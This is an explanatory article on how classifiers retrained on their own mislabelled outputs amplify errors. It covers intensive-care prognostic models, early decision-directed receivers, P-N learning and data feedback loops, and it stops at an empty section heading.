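# Classifiers trained on their own false positives: how the errors feed back, stay hidden and come to light

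## What does it mean to train a classifier on its own false positives?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, files into malware and harmless software, or hospital patients into those likely to deteriorate and the rest. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect past cases, label each with its class, and fit the program to this training data until its answers agree well enough with the labels. Once the classifier is in use, new cases accumulate, and at some point the developers retrain it, which means fitting it again on data that includes the new cases.

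Problems start when the labels on the new cases come from the classifier's own earlier answers, because some of those answers were wrong. If the classifier flags a harmless case, the case enters the data as a confirmed hit, and after the next update the classifier is more likely to flag similar harmless cases. A cycle like this, in which a classifier is retrained on its own errors as labels, is an error feedback loop. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call the resulting deterioration error amplification. They argue that in the extreme case the model predicts its own outputs instead of what its developers wanted to know.

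### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A typical classifier first produces a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that its developers read as a probability. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. In an example from Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a spam filter gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more missed spam, so where to set it depends on which mistake is worse. Bursztein (2018) reports in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* that Gmail's developers reduced the share of good mail that lands in the spam folder to 0.05%, and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox.

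By convention, the positive class is the one a classifier is meant to detect, and everything else is negative. Each decision then has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a flagged case that belongs to the positive class, and a false positive is a flagged case that does not. A false negative is an unflagged case that belongs to the positive class, and a true negative is an unflagged case that does not.

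Developers summarise these outcomes in ratios, and the loop is hard to follow without keeping them apart:

- The false positive rate is the share of all cases outside the sought class that the classifier flags: false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that truly belong to the sought class: true positives divided by everything flagged.
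- Recall is the share of the sought class that the classifier finds: true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives.

A spam filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it marks as spam, while its precision is the share of mail in the spam folder that is actually spam. A filter can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Calculating any of these ratios requires knowing the true label, meaning what a case really is. Training data contain only the recorded label, which retraining treats as correct.

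### The same case, with opposite labels

Training a classifier on its own false positives can improve it when they are labelled as negatives, and engineers in computer vision do this on purpose. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) applies the technique to a program that finds faces in photographs. Candidate regions without a face can outnumber those with one by 100 to 1, so detectors are usually trained on a random sample of the background, and they tend to raise false alarms on difficult patches that the sample left out. Wan and colleagues trained a detector in the usual way and ran it over the training images. They collected the regions where it reported a face but human annotators had marked none, or none that overlapped enough, and trained it again with those regions added as background. On a standard test set of 2,845 images, the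 retrained detector clearly beat the same detector without this step. The technique, called hard negative mining, goes back to work by Sung and Poggio in 1994.

Security companies make the same correction more slowly. Users report harmless files that the malware detector blocked, and the company corrects the errors in a later update. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) points out that users must wait for that update, and that some will not want to hand over private documents to prove that the files are harmless. The paper proposes adjusting the deployed detector immediately instead.

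Both corrections work because the label comes from somewhere other than the detector, either an annotator's box around a face or a user who knows the file. The false positive is returned with the label "negative", and retraining lowers the scores of cases that resemble it. In an error feedback loop, the same case with the same features is returned with the label "positive", so retraining raises those scores. Fitting works the same way in both situations, by matching the model to the labels it is given.

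### How a false alarm gets recorded as a hit

A classifier trains on its own false positives most directly when it labels its own training data, with no human involved. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so developers sometimes let the deployed model assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to new cases and then train it on them. This is an accepted technique and often helps. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) describes a deployed model that retrains itself on a selection of its own predictions, with a step for repairing wrong labels. It reports that self-updating models generally did better on unfamiliar data than models that were not updated. But a particular error can grow even as the model improves overall. In an image-classification experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds, with the model supplying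 either 50% or 80% of the labels on new samples. The model's bias towards the answer "dog" increased in both settings, and faster with the larger share of model-made labels. Average accuracy still rose, by 2.4% and 1.6%, because the model had more data to learn from.

A decision can also change the outcome, or the record used in place of the outcome. In Adam and colleagues' leading example, from intensive care, a model wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill, clinicians move the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies early. The record now contains a death that matches the prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar hypothetical case through retraining. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine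 that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient goes without it and dies, as do others like them, and the recalibrated model gives such patients a 0% chance of survival.

In these medical cases, the recorded label is literally correct, because the patient did die. It is wrong only as an answer to the clinicians' question, which was whether the patient would have died with full treatment. The true label is what would have happened without the mistaken decision. Nobody observes that, so nobody can identify the false positive afterwards with certainty.

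When the training data record a proxy for what the classifier is meant to detect, a decision may change only the proxy. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, discuss arrests as a proxy for crime, which is a poor one if the police are much more likely to arrest members of some groups. If a flag leads to an arrest and the training data count arrests, an innocent person enters the data as a positive. Pagan and colleagues add that a decision that alters an outcome creates a feedback loop only if somebody reuses that outcome, for instance in retraining. Without reuse, the decision can still injure a patient or lead to a wrongful arrest, but it does not make the classifier worse.

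The remaining way for a false positive to become a training label is for a reviewer to confirm it. A reviewer who judged the case independently would catch many false alarms, but reviewers usually see the machine's verdict first. Adam and colleagues warn that seeing a prediction may bias clinicians, and suggest recording their opinions both before and just after they see it, for a random fraction of patients. Otherwise the collected labels mix human and machine error with no way to separate them. Their simulations don't include reviewers' behaviour, so they don't measure this bias. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of clinicians on 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that warns of deteriorating patients. The clinicians disagreed with 34 of the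 alerts, so confirmation was not automatic there.

The routes can also combine, and they differ in how many false alarms they let through. Adam and colleagues express this as the propagation probability p, the chance that a false positive is recorded in the data as a positive. This probability is 1 if the model labels its own data and nobody filters the result, and lower if a reviewer rejects some of the false alarms.

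### Why a 1% error rate can spoil the positive class

The damage p = 1 can do depends heavily on how rare the sought class is. Suppose a database covers 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 truly belong to the sought class. The classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. These figures are invented, but 90% recall with a 1% false positive rate would count as good performance in many applications.

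| | Truly sought | Not sought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flagged people, 900 belong to the target class, a precision of about 8%. If all 10,890 are added to the training data as confirmed positives, about 92% of the new positive labels are wrong. Human review lowers that share only to the extent that reviewers catch the false positives.

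The false hits outnumber the true ones because 1% of a very large group is a larger number than 90% of a very small one. Even at a much lower false positive rate, the 0.05% that Bursztein gives for Gmail, the same search would produce about 500 false hits beside the 900 true ones, so more than a third of the new positive labels would be wrong.

False positives can be a small share of all the labels but a large share of the recorded positives, from which a classifier learns what the sought class looks like. The 9,990 wrong labels are 1% of all the labels in the database. Adam and colleagues similarly calculate that a false positive rate of 1% corrupts 0.99% of the data when 99% of cases are negative, and 0.01% when only 1% are negative. They conclude that no single false positive rate is safe for every task. In their first case, only 1% of the data truly belong to the sought class, so nearly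 half of the recorded positives would be wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't help either. The classifier in the example is 99% accurate, but one that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate. Google illustrates this weakness with a class that makes up 1% of cases. The effect of the wrong labels on the next version also depends on how many older, sound labels they join.

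### What the loop is not

Training data contain wrong labels for many ordinary reasons, such as tired annotators and typing errors. Researchers call this label noise and sort it by what the errors depend on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines symmetric noise as flipping every label with the same fixed probability, class-conditional noise as depending only on the true class, and instance-dependent noise as depending on the individual case as well. An error feedback loop produces an extreme form of instance-dependent noise. When p is 1, a negative case gets the wrong label if and only if its score reaches the threshold. The errors therefore resemble one another, and a classifier can learn them as if they were a real pattern, which it can hardly do with randomly scattered errors. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep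 Neural Networks* (2020), most methods for coping with label noise assume that the errors do not depend on the individual case, which is false for errors from a feedback loop. Adam and colleagues tested three ways of detecting wrong labels on income data. All three beat chance when the errors were random, but had more difficulty when the errors came from a loop. On credit-risk data, none of them beat chance at detecting the loop's errors.

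Data poisoning leaves similar traces, but an attacker causes it deliberately. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it by the attacker's power to insert or modify training samples. Its glossary entry for *label flipping* covers the variant in which the attacker can change only the labels. An error feedback loop also flips labels, but nobody intends it, so a defence that looks for an attacker will not find one.

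Concept drift is a change in the world itself. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists examples from medicine: patients grow older on average, treatments improve, and hospitals change how they take measurements. A model that was right five years ago becomes wrong, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on fresh data. In an error feedback loop, the recorded labels change even though the people and their true labels may not, and retraining causes the harm. The two are hard to separate in practice because drift is the main reason developers retrain. The vocabulary is also confusing, since Balcarcel and colleagues use "model drift" for changes that the model itself causes by influencing treatment.

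The opposite of a self-fulfilling false alarm is a correct alarm that leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and clinicians prevent it by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. Balcarcel and colleagues describe such a model as a victim of its own success. The record shows an alarm with no fall in blood pressure after it, so the true positive looks like a false one, and retraining teaches the model to assign lower risk to the kind of patients it helped. Adam and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of error amplification because, they say, it needs different remedies.

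The Toronto study shows why that separation matters. Colacci and colleagues used what they had observed with CHARTwatch to estimate how averted outcomes affect retraining. The effect of any one retraining was a change of less than 2% in the AUC, but the effects added up over time. The AUC measures how well the scores rank patients who deteriorate above those who do not. They also tested removing from the retraining data every patient who had an alert and then no bad outcome, and found that this may help. The same remedy would do little against an error feedback loop, because a patient whom a false alarm steered towards the predicted outcome has both an alert and a bad outcome on record, and so stays in the data.

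## How does one wrong label turn into many?

Signal-processing engineers met this problem in the 1960s. Their classifier was a receiver, a device that decides whether a noisy measurement contains a signal. A receiver works best when its designers know what the signal looks like and how often it occurs. If they didn't know, the receiver could estimate this from past measurements that somebody had labelled correctly. When nobody could label them, the receiver treated its own past decisions as the correct labels, a method called decision-directed learning.

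### Receivers that learned from their own decisions

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, compared a machine that had a teacher with one that used its own output instead. Both had to detect a fixed but unknown pattern that occurred at random. The taught machine converges with probability one to a matched filter, the best possible detector for the pattern, but the untaught machine does not.

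Kazakos (1974), in *Optimal Design of an Unsupervised Adaptive Classifier with Unknown Priors*, describes Scudder's method, in which a machine estimates a pattern by averaging the measurements it has classified as containing that pattern. Some of those measurements are noise that happened to resemble the pattern, and some real occurrences are missing because noise had distorted them. These errors bias the estimate, and more data doesn't remove the bias because the machine selects new measurements in the same faulty way. The bias is small, though, and Scudder found that the untaught machine performs almost as well as the taught one in any practical case.

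A worse outcome is possible. Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, studied a receiver that has to learn how often the signal occurs. It uses the share of its own past decisions in favour of the signal as the estimate. If q is the estimate after n measurements, the next one is

q + (d − q) / (n + 1),

where d is 1 if the receiver decides that the new measurement contains the signal and 0 if it decides otherwise. The estimate also affects the decision. When q is high, weak evidence is enough for the receiver to report a signal, and when q is low it takes strong evidence. A series of wrong decisions can therefore distort the estimate, which causes more wrong decisions. Davisson and Schwartz call this a runaway. In the end the estimate reaches 0 or 1, and the receiver gives the same answer whatever it measures.

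Suppose the signal is present in 70% of measurements and raises the reading by one standard deviation of the noise. A receiver that starts with the correct estimate of 70% will report a signal about 83% of the time, because when the evidence is this weak, the more common answer is usually the better guess. The receiver updates its estimate from its own reports, so the estimate drifts up towards 83%. At an estimate of 83%, it reports a signal about 94% of the time, so the drift continues. If the signal instead raises the reading by three standard deviations, the receiver reports it about 71% of the time, and the estimate settles there, slightly too high.

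Davisson and Schwartz proved that a runaway always has some probability of happening, and that it is certain when the signal is too weak relative to the noise. They also found it "quite improbable" once the signal is moderately strong. So in this early theory, whether the loop ruins the classifier or does it little harm depends on how well the classifier could separate the classes to begin with.

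Kazakos then corrected the estimate so that it converges to the true frequency. His correction requires knowing exactly how the measurements are distributed with and without the signal. Developers usually train a classifier on examples because they lack that knowledge, so they can't apply his correction directly.

Self-training means training a classifier on its own pseudo-labels. *Self-Training* (2022) treats decision-directed learning as another name for it. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) describes learning from one's own decisions as probably the earliest idea for using unlabelled data in classification, and cites Scudder among the first examples.

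### The definition of error amplification

The definition that Adam and colleagues gave in 2022 describes deployed classifiers whose false positives can change the recorded outcome. Each case has features x and a true label y, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The classifier computes a score f(x) and flags the case if the score is at least the threshold τ. The recorded label, ŷ, then follows from three rules:

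- If y = 1, then ŷ = 1, whether or not the classifier flagged the case.
- If y = 0 and the classifier flagged the case, then ŷ = 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
- If y = 0 and the classifier did not flag the case, then ŷ = 0.

The next classifier is the one that best fits these records. In symbols, its parameters are

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ L(ŷ, f_θ(x)) ],

where L is the loss, a measure of how far a score lies from the recorded label, and the average runs over the data that accumulated under the previous parameters θₜ. The true label y does not appear in this formula.

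Under these rules, a false positive may become a recorded positive, but a false negative keeps its correct label. This is a reasonable assumption in intensive care. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, the clinicians continue treatment and the patient still dies. Adam and colleagues add that their results would hold with positives and negatives swapped if only false negatives could change the records. In self-training, both kinds of error enter the data, because a positive the classifier mistakes for a negative gets a negative pseudo-label.

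Under these rules, if a share s of a group of similar cases is truly positive, the recorded share of positives is s when the classifier doesn't flag the group and s + p(1 − s) when it does. With p = 1, the recorded share for a flagged group is always 1, so a group in which 60% of cases are positive looks the same in the records as one in which all of them are.

### Why the decision boundary moves

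The decision boundary separates the cases that a classifier flags from those it doesn't. False positives all lie on the flagged side, mostly close to the boundary if the classifier has any skill, because negative cases become rarer as scores rise. Adam and colleagues give the example of a negative case with a score of 0.51 and a threshold of 0.5. The case is only just flagged, but its recorded label is 1, the same as for a case with a score of 0.99. Fitting the next model to that label pushes the case's score from 0.51 towards 1.

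Training a classifier to score one case higher usually raises the scores of similar cases too. The classifier is useful on new data because it generalises from one case to others like it. A case that previously scored 0.48 may now score 0.53, although its own label has not changed. The decision boundary has moved towards the negatives, and the next false positives come from the region it has just crossed.

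This can be followed by hand in another invented example. Suppose a classifier sorts cases into seven score bands of 100 cases each, and the share of true positives rises from 5% in the lowest band to 80% in the highest. The classifier estimates each band's share by averaging the recorded shares in that band and the bands next to it, and it flags every band with an estimate of at least 0.5. In each round, it classifies 700 new cases with the same true shares after training on the previous round's records. The first round uses correct labels, and p is 1.

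| | True share | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, band 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Estimate, band 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Estimate, band 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Estimate, band 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Estimate, band 5 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Estimate, band 6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
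| Estimate, band 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bands flagged | | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| True false positive rate | | 13% | 26% | 41% | 41% |
| True precision | | 70% | 62% | 54% | 54% |
| Recorded precision | | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In round 1 the model flags bands 6 and 7, which contain 140 true positives and 60 false ones. All 200 enter the records as positives. Band 5's own records are unchanged and still correct, but the recorded share of positives in band 6, its upper neighbour, has risen from 0.60 to 1.00. That raises the estimate for band 5 from 0.46 to 0.59, so the model flags it in round 2. The model flags band 4 in round 3 for the same reason.

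The spread stops at band 3, where the true share is so low that even a neighbour with a recorded share of 1.00 raises the estimate only to 0.43. By then the model flags 183 of the 448 true negatives, up from 60 at the start. It also finds 86% of the true positives instead of 56%, as it would with a lower threshold, although nobody has changed the threshold. None of this shows in the recorded precision.

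With p = 0.5, half of the false positives return to the records as negatives. The recorded share in band 6 is then 0.80, which is still enough to push band 5 over the threshold, to 0.52. Band 4 reaches only 0.42, so the error spreads by one band and stops. With p = 0.25, band 5 reaches only 0.49 and the error doesn't spread. The model still makes its original 60 false positives in every round, but their number doesn't grow. Some of these results are close. With p = 1, band 4 exceeds the threshold by less than one percentage point, and catching even one false positive in twenty would have kept it below.

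If 60 of the 700 labels in round 1 had instead been wrong at random, in both directions, the average estimate for band 5 would have risen only from 0.457 to 0.464, because the two kinds of error would have partly cancelled. Random errors move every estimate towards 0.5 but, on average, not past it, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

The errors cancel out only if they run in both directions. If all 60 had turned negatives into positives, but at random places, the estimate for band 5 would have reached 0.53, enough for the model to flag it. In the loop, the same number of wrong labels raises the estimate to 0.59 because they are beside the boundary. As the boundary moves from round to round, the new errors move with it, so the loop keeps adding them where they have the most effect.

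### Full adoption of the predictions in intensive care

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested the mechanism on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The records cover 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours from 1996 to 2019, and about 10% of the patients died. The researchers trained a model to predict death from measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory values, then replayed the later years as if the hospital had been using the model.

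The researchers simulated the loop by changing the records. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the recorded outcome to death with a fixed probability, which corresponds to p and which they call the clinicians' trust in the model. They then updated the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to give the intended false positive rate. They left the test records unchanged.

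With full trust, every false prediction of death comes true in the data, and the false positive rate "grows uncontrollably" with the number of updates. In one run, logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, started with a false positive rate of 20%. The rate kept climbing while the AUC, which measures ranking, remained stable. A plot of artificial data with two features showed that the decision boundary had moved into the region of the negatives, but the order of the cases had hardly changed.

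Resetting the threshold after each update did not prevent the rise. The researchers calculated the new threshold partly from the altered records, in which earlier false positives already counted as deaths, so a threshold that met the target in their calculation missed it on patients with correct labels. The rise was worse when the threshold stayed fixed.

Without the feedback loop, regular updates kept a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) current, and it did much better than a version trained only on the first two years of data. With the loop, the version that had not been updated for two decades did better than the updated one.

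The update method also made a large difference. A single adjustment on the newest data alone produced the steepest rise in false positives. Refitting the model on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for this hospital because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. The rise was smallest when the researchers added the new data to the original training data, so that the wrong labels were mixed with many correct ones.

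Runs on shuffled data show how strong this protection can be. A model trained on 100 patients went from a false positive rate of 5% to 25.4% after 40 new cases, while one trained on 1,000 patients was still at 5.1% after 440. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each reading dates from when a statistical test first detected the loop, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. On simple artificial data with ten features, the model's performance fell at first but recovered without intervention once enough correct labels had accumulated for it to learn the true pattern despite the wrong ones.

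Lower trust slowed the growth. The researchers also let simulated clinicians make their own false positives, at rates from 1% to 20%, but this changed the curves very little. The model's false positive rate mattered much more.

In another variant, the simulated clinicians trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of tree-based model but not with the random forest. The researchers measured the rate on the original training data, where the random forest looked better as its threshold rose. The clinicians therefore trusted it more while its performance on new patients declined.

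### What speeds up the growth and what slows it

In the 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues repeated the experiment more systematically. Using about 31,000 samples from the same hospital, they trained five models, from logistic regression to a neural network with four hidden layers, to predict death within 48 hours. They first trained each model on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated it every year until 2019 and tested it on the following year's patients. They ran each model with ten random starting points.

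These are also simulations, and nearly all set p to 1. The researchers took the outcomes in the old records as the true labels and changed some of them by rule, so nobody died because of a prediction.

Adam and colleagues first looked at the threshold. Developers often choose it to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On the intensive-care data, this gave a false positive rate of 19%. They also tried setting a minimum acceptable performance and choosing the threshold with the lowest false positive rate that still met it, which gave a rate of 9%. From about 2002 onwards, the models with the lower rate had the better AUC on average, with both one and four hidden layers. Maximising the F1 score gave a better F1 score at the start, but a worse one by the end in the four-layer network.

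If 10 of every 100 patients die, a false positive rate of 19% turns about 17 of the 90 survivors into recorded deaths, so false deaths outnumber real ones from the first update. At a rate of 9%, there are about 8 false deaths and 10 real ones. A higher threshold also limits the spread in the seven-band example. If the model flags only bands at 0.65 or above, it starts with band 7 alone, adds band 6 in the next round and stops there, with a false positive rate of 13% instead of 41%.

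The next factor was the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit. Capacity made no clear difference at an initial false positive rate of 10%, but at 20% the deeper networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression. Without the loop, the four-layer network's flexibility made it the better model once it had enough data, but that flexibility also let it fit the wrong labels more closely when the loop was present.

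Regularisation techniques keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Adam and colleagues tried two common ones on the four-layer network at a false positive rate of 20%. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. Both substantially slowed the deterioration and also improved the network before any update, with dropout working slightly better.

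There is reason for caution about the advice to prefer simple models. Most of these comparisons use the AUC, and the 2020 study found that the AUC of a logistic regression can stay stable while its false positive rate climbs. The simplest model may therefore look more robust than it is.

In the seven-band example, however, a more flexible model would have helped. The error spreads because the model smooths over neighbouring bands, and a model that estimated each band separately would never have gone beyond the first two. But real patients don't come in bands of 100 with known shares, and a flexible model has to guess from a few similar cases, some of them wrongly labelled. The experiments are better evidence on this point than the example, but they don't show that simplicity always helps.

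Adam and colleagues also tested whether frequent updates do more harm than rare ones, using income data and a shuffled version of the hospital data. They compared updating on all the data accumulated so far with updating on a sliding window, which drops old cases as new ones arrive. In both setups, the model started with 5,000 samples and was updated after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new ones.

Frequent updates were clearly worse with the sliding window, but the frequency of updates made no significant difference with accumulated data. The difference with the sliding window appeared only after the window had moved past the original training data, when every case in it dated from the time the model was in use.

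Suppose that developers start with 10,000 correctly labelled patients and add 20,000 new ones, of whom 18,000 would have survived, and that the false positive rate stays at 19%. Then 3,420 of the new patients are wrongly labelled as deaths. These errors make up 11.4% of the accumulated data, but 17.1% of a sliding window that holds only the new patients. Halfway through, they would make up 8.6% of the accumulated data, so early updates use cleaner records than later ones. Adam and colleagues give this as part of their explanation for why errors did not build up over many small updates as they had expected. A sliding window lacks this protection, although it makes sense when old cases no longer resemble new ones.

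In the 2022 paper's only comparison with p below 1, a model with a false positive rate of 20% and p = 0.5 deteriorated considerably less than one with a rate of 10% and p = 1. This was unexpected because both models put about the same number of wrong labels into the first update.

Adam and colleagues point out that the two models mislabel different patients. Raising the threshold removes the false positives closest to it, but every remaining one still becomes a recorded death. Halving p corrects the labels of a random half of all the false positives. This plausibly explains the gap, because correctly labelled survivors are then mixed in with the false deaths, and the next model is trained on contradictory labels for similar patients instead of a consistent pattern.

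With p = 1 and a false positive rate of 19%, recorded mortality would jump from 10% to about 27% in the first year, which a hospital could hardly overlook. Adam and colleagues called their 2020 study a worst-case analysis. A loop in a real hospital would probably have a much lower p, so the simulated curves are a poor guide to how fast it would grow.

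## When do the errors grow, and when do they die out?

In the intensive-care simulations, almost nothing removed a false positive from the records once it had entered them. Many systems that learn from their own output have a way to remove errors, and they improve. Kalal, Matas and Mikolajczyk (*P-N Learning*, 2010) calculated how good the correction has to be for a program that follows an object through a video.

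### Correction by two imperfect checkers

A user marks an object, such as a car, in the first frame of a video. A classifier then scans about 10,000 patches of each later frame and decides which show the car. It has to learn what the car looks like from other angles, but nobody labels the later frames. Earlier trackers trained on their own detections and, according to Kalal and colleagues, broke down as soon as they made a mistake.

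Kalal and colleagues added two checkers that use information the classifier does not. The classifier labels each patch separately, but a single car can only be in one place at a time, and it moves along a path. A simple motion tracker estimates this path, and the checkers use it only if the patch at the end of the path still closely resembles the one the user marked. The P-checker relabels missed patches near the path as positive, and the N-checker relabels detections far from the path as negative. The classifier trains on the corrected labels before the next round.

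Both checkers make mistakes. The N-checker's recall, R₋, is the share of the classifier's false positives that it corrects, and its precision, P₋, is the share of its corrections that are right. R₊ and P₊ are the P-checker's recall and precision in correcting false negatives.

Suppose the classifier currently makes a false positives and b false negatives. The N-checker removes R₋a of the false positives. Because only a share P₋ of its corrections are right, it also turns R₋a(1 − P₋)/P₋ true positives into false negatives. The P-checker likewise removes R₊b false negatives and creates R₊b(1 − P₊)/P₊ false positives. Each old error therefore contributes to the next round as follows:

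| | From each old false positive | From each old false negative |
|---|---|---|
| New false positives | 1 − R₋ | R₊(1 − P₊)/P₊ |
| New false negatives | R₋(1 − P₋)/P₋ | 1 − R₊ |

These four numbers form a matrix, and each round multiplies the pair (a, b) by it. The matrix's two eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain mixtures of the two errors. The errors shrink towards zero if both eigenvalues are below 1 and grow if either is above 1.

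The symmetric case is easy to calculate. Suppose both checkers have a recall of 0.5 and the same precision, and the classifier starts with 100 errors of each kind:

| Checker precision | Errors removed | Errors created | Left after one round | Largest eigenvalue | Left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 0.625 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 1.25 | about 305 |

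The break-even precision is 0.5 because at that precision there is one wrong change for every correct one. Recall doesn't affect this threshold, only how fast the errors grow or die out. With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is 0.925, so the errors die out, but slowly.

As long as both checkers have recall above zero, the condition on the eigenvalues simplifies to P₊ + P₋ > 1, where P₊ and P₋ are the checkers' precisions. A poor checker can therefore be useful beside a very good one. In a video of a panda that kept changing its pose, the P-checker was right only 31% of the time and the N-checker 96%. The largest eigenvalue was 0.99, just below the limit of 1. The detector's recall rose from 1% to 16%, but its precision fell from 79% to 51%.

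Kalal and colleagues first tested the theory with simulated checkers on one video. The detector improved when the checkers' precision and recall were at least 0.5 and deteriorated when they were lower. With the real checkers, both eigenvalues were below 1 in all ten test videos, and detection improved overall in each. In the video of a long car chase with many similar cars, the detector's precision rose from 36% to 90%.

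They also found that even a perfect checker does harm if it works alone. The detector's precision fell when it used only a perfect P-checker, which adds positive examples, and its recall fell when it used only a perfect N-checker, which adds negative ones. Retraining a classifier only on its confirmed hits could therefore do harm, even if every confirmation is correct.

The matrix leaves out one important cause of growth, which is that a classifier can generalise from wrong labels to similar cases. Errors spread this way in the seven-band example, which had no checker. In the matrix, having no checkers makes both recalls zero, so each error carries over and the totals stay constant. Because the matrix includes only the errors that checkers remove or create, eigenvalues below 1 don't guarantee that a real classifier will improve. The matrix also assumes that the checkers' quality never changes.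 In practice, they may be unable to find some errors at all, and Kalal and colleagues expect the total to level off above zero in that case.

### A steady supply of human labels

Developers can also leave the wrong labels in the data and keep adding correct ones. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto analyse a training set that grows in every round by m samples labelled by people and k samples labelled by the current model. They ask how far the model's bias can drift, for example how far the share of pictures it labels "dog" can move from the true share.

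Their result depends on the calibration error δ, a limit on how much bias a single round of training adds. If 70% of the training labels are "nurse" and the model answers "nurse" 72% of the time, it has added two percentage points. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total drift never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ.

The bound comes from a balance between the two sources of labels. Suppose the training data have drifted by B. The next model drifts by up to B + δ, so its k labels can increase the drift in the data, while the m human labels, which have no drift, reduce it. The two effects balance when k(B + δ)/(m + k) = B, which gives B = kδ/m. The model is then off by B + δ, which equals the bound.

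With as many model labels as human ones (k = m), the bound is 2δ. With nine model labels for every human one (k = 9m), it is 10δ, so a calibration error of two points could become 20. With no new human labels (m = 0), the formula divides by zero, and there is no finite limit.

The more detailed formula behind the bound shows that the drift can grow only slowly when m = 0. If developers start with 50,000 correct labels and add 5,000 model labels per round, the drift is at most about 3.3δ after 90 rounds and 5.6δ after 990. This upper limit keeps rising, roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size, because the original labels make up a shrinking share of the data.

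This assumes that δ limits what each round adds. The limit must hold for any labels the loop produces, and δ must not increase as the data grow. The kinds of cases must also stay the same, and the model must label a random sample of them. A deployed classifier that stores only the cases it flags does not meet this last condition.

A classifier that always gives its best guess can easily have a large δ. Taori and Hashimoto's example is a set of pictures of healthcare workers in which nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses, and two-thirds are nurses. The best guess for every picture is "nurse", so the model labels all new pictures that way. If the new pictures double the data, the recorded share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that answered "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would make more mistakes on individual pictures but keep the share at 67%. Davisson and Schwartz's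 receiver drifted because it also chose the more common answer when the evidence was weak.

The experiments mostly followed the theory. In the dog experiment, δ was small, and the share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. The drift was larger when Taori and Hashimoto trained each new model on only 50,000 samples, because the calibration error stopped shrinking as the data grew.

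A second experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking, with women in about 70% of the selected pictures. The first model labelled 90% of these pictures female, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. For activities that mostly showed men, the bias grew towards men. The bound soon exceeded 100% female labels, so it was no help here.

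In a third experiment, Taori and Hashimoto trained a small language model on its own sentence completions and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled its completions approximately at random, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per completion over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted bound. They attribute this to the lack of any guarantee on the calibration error for that method.

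A classifier can also drift only a little and still make many mistakes. If it wrongly flags 100 people and misses 100 others, the share it flags is exactly right. The bound limits the imbalance between false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't guarantee that either kind will disappear.

### Why retraining on predictions can raise accuracy

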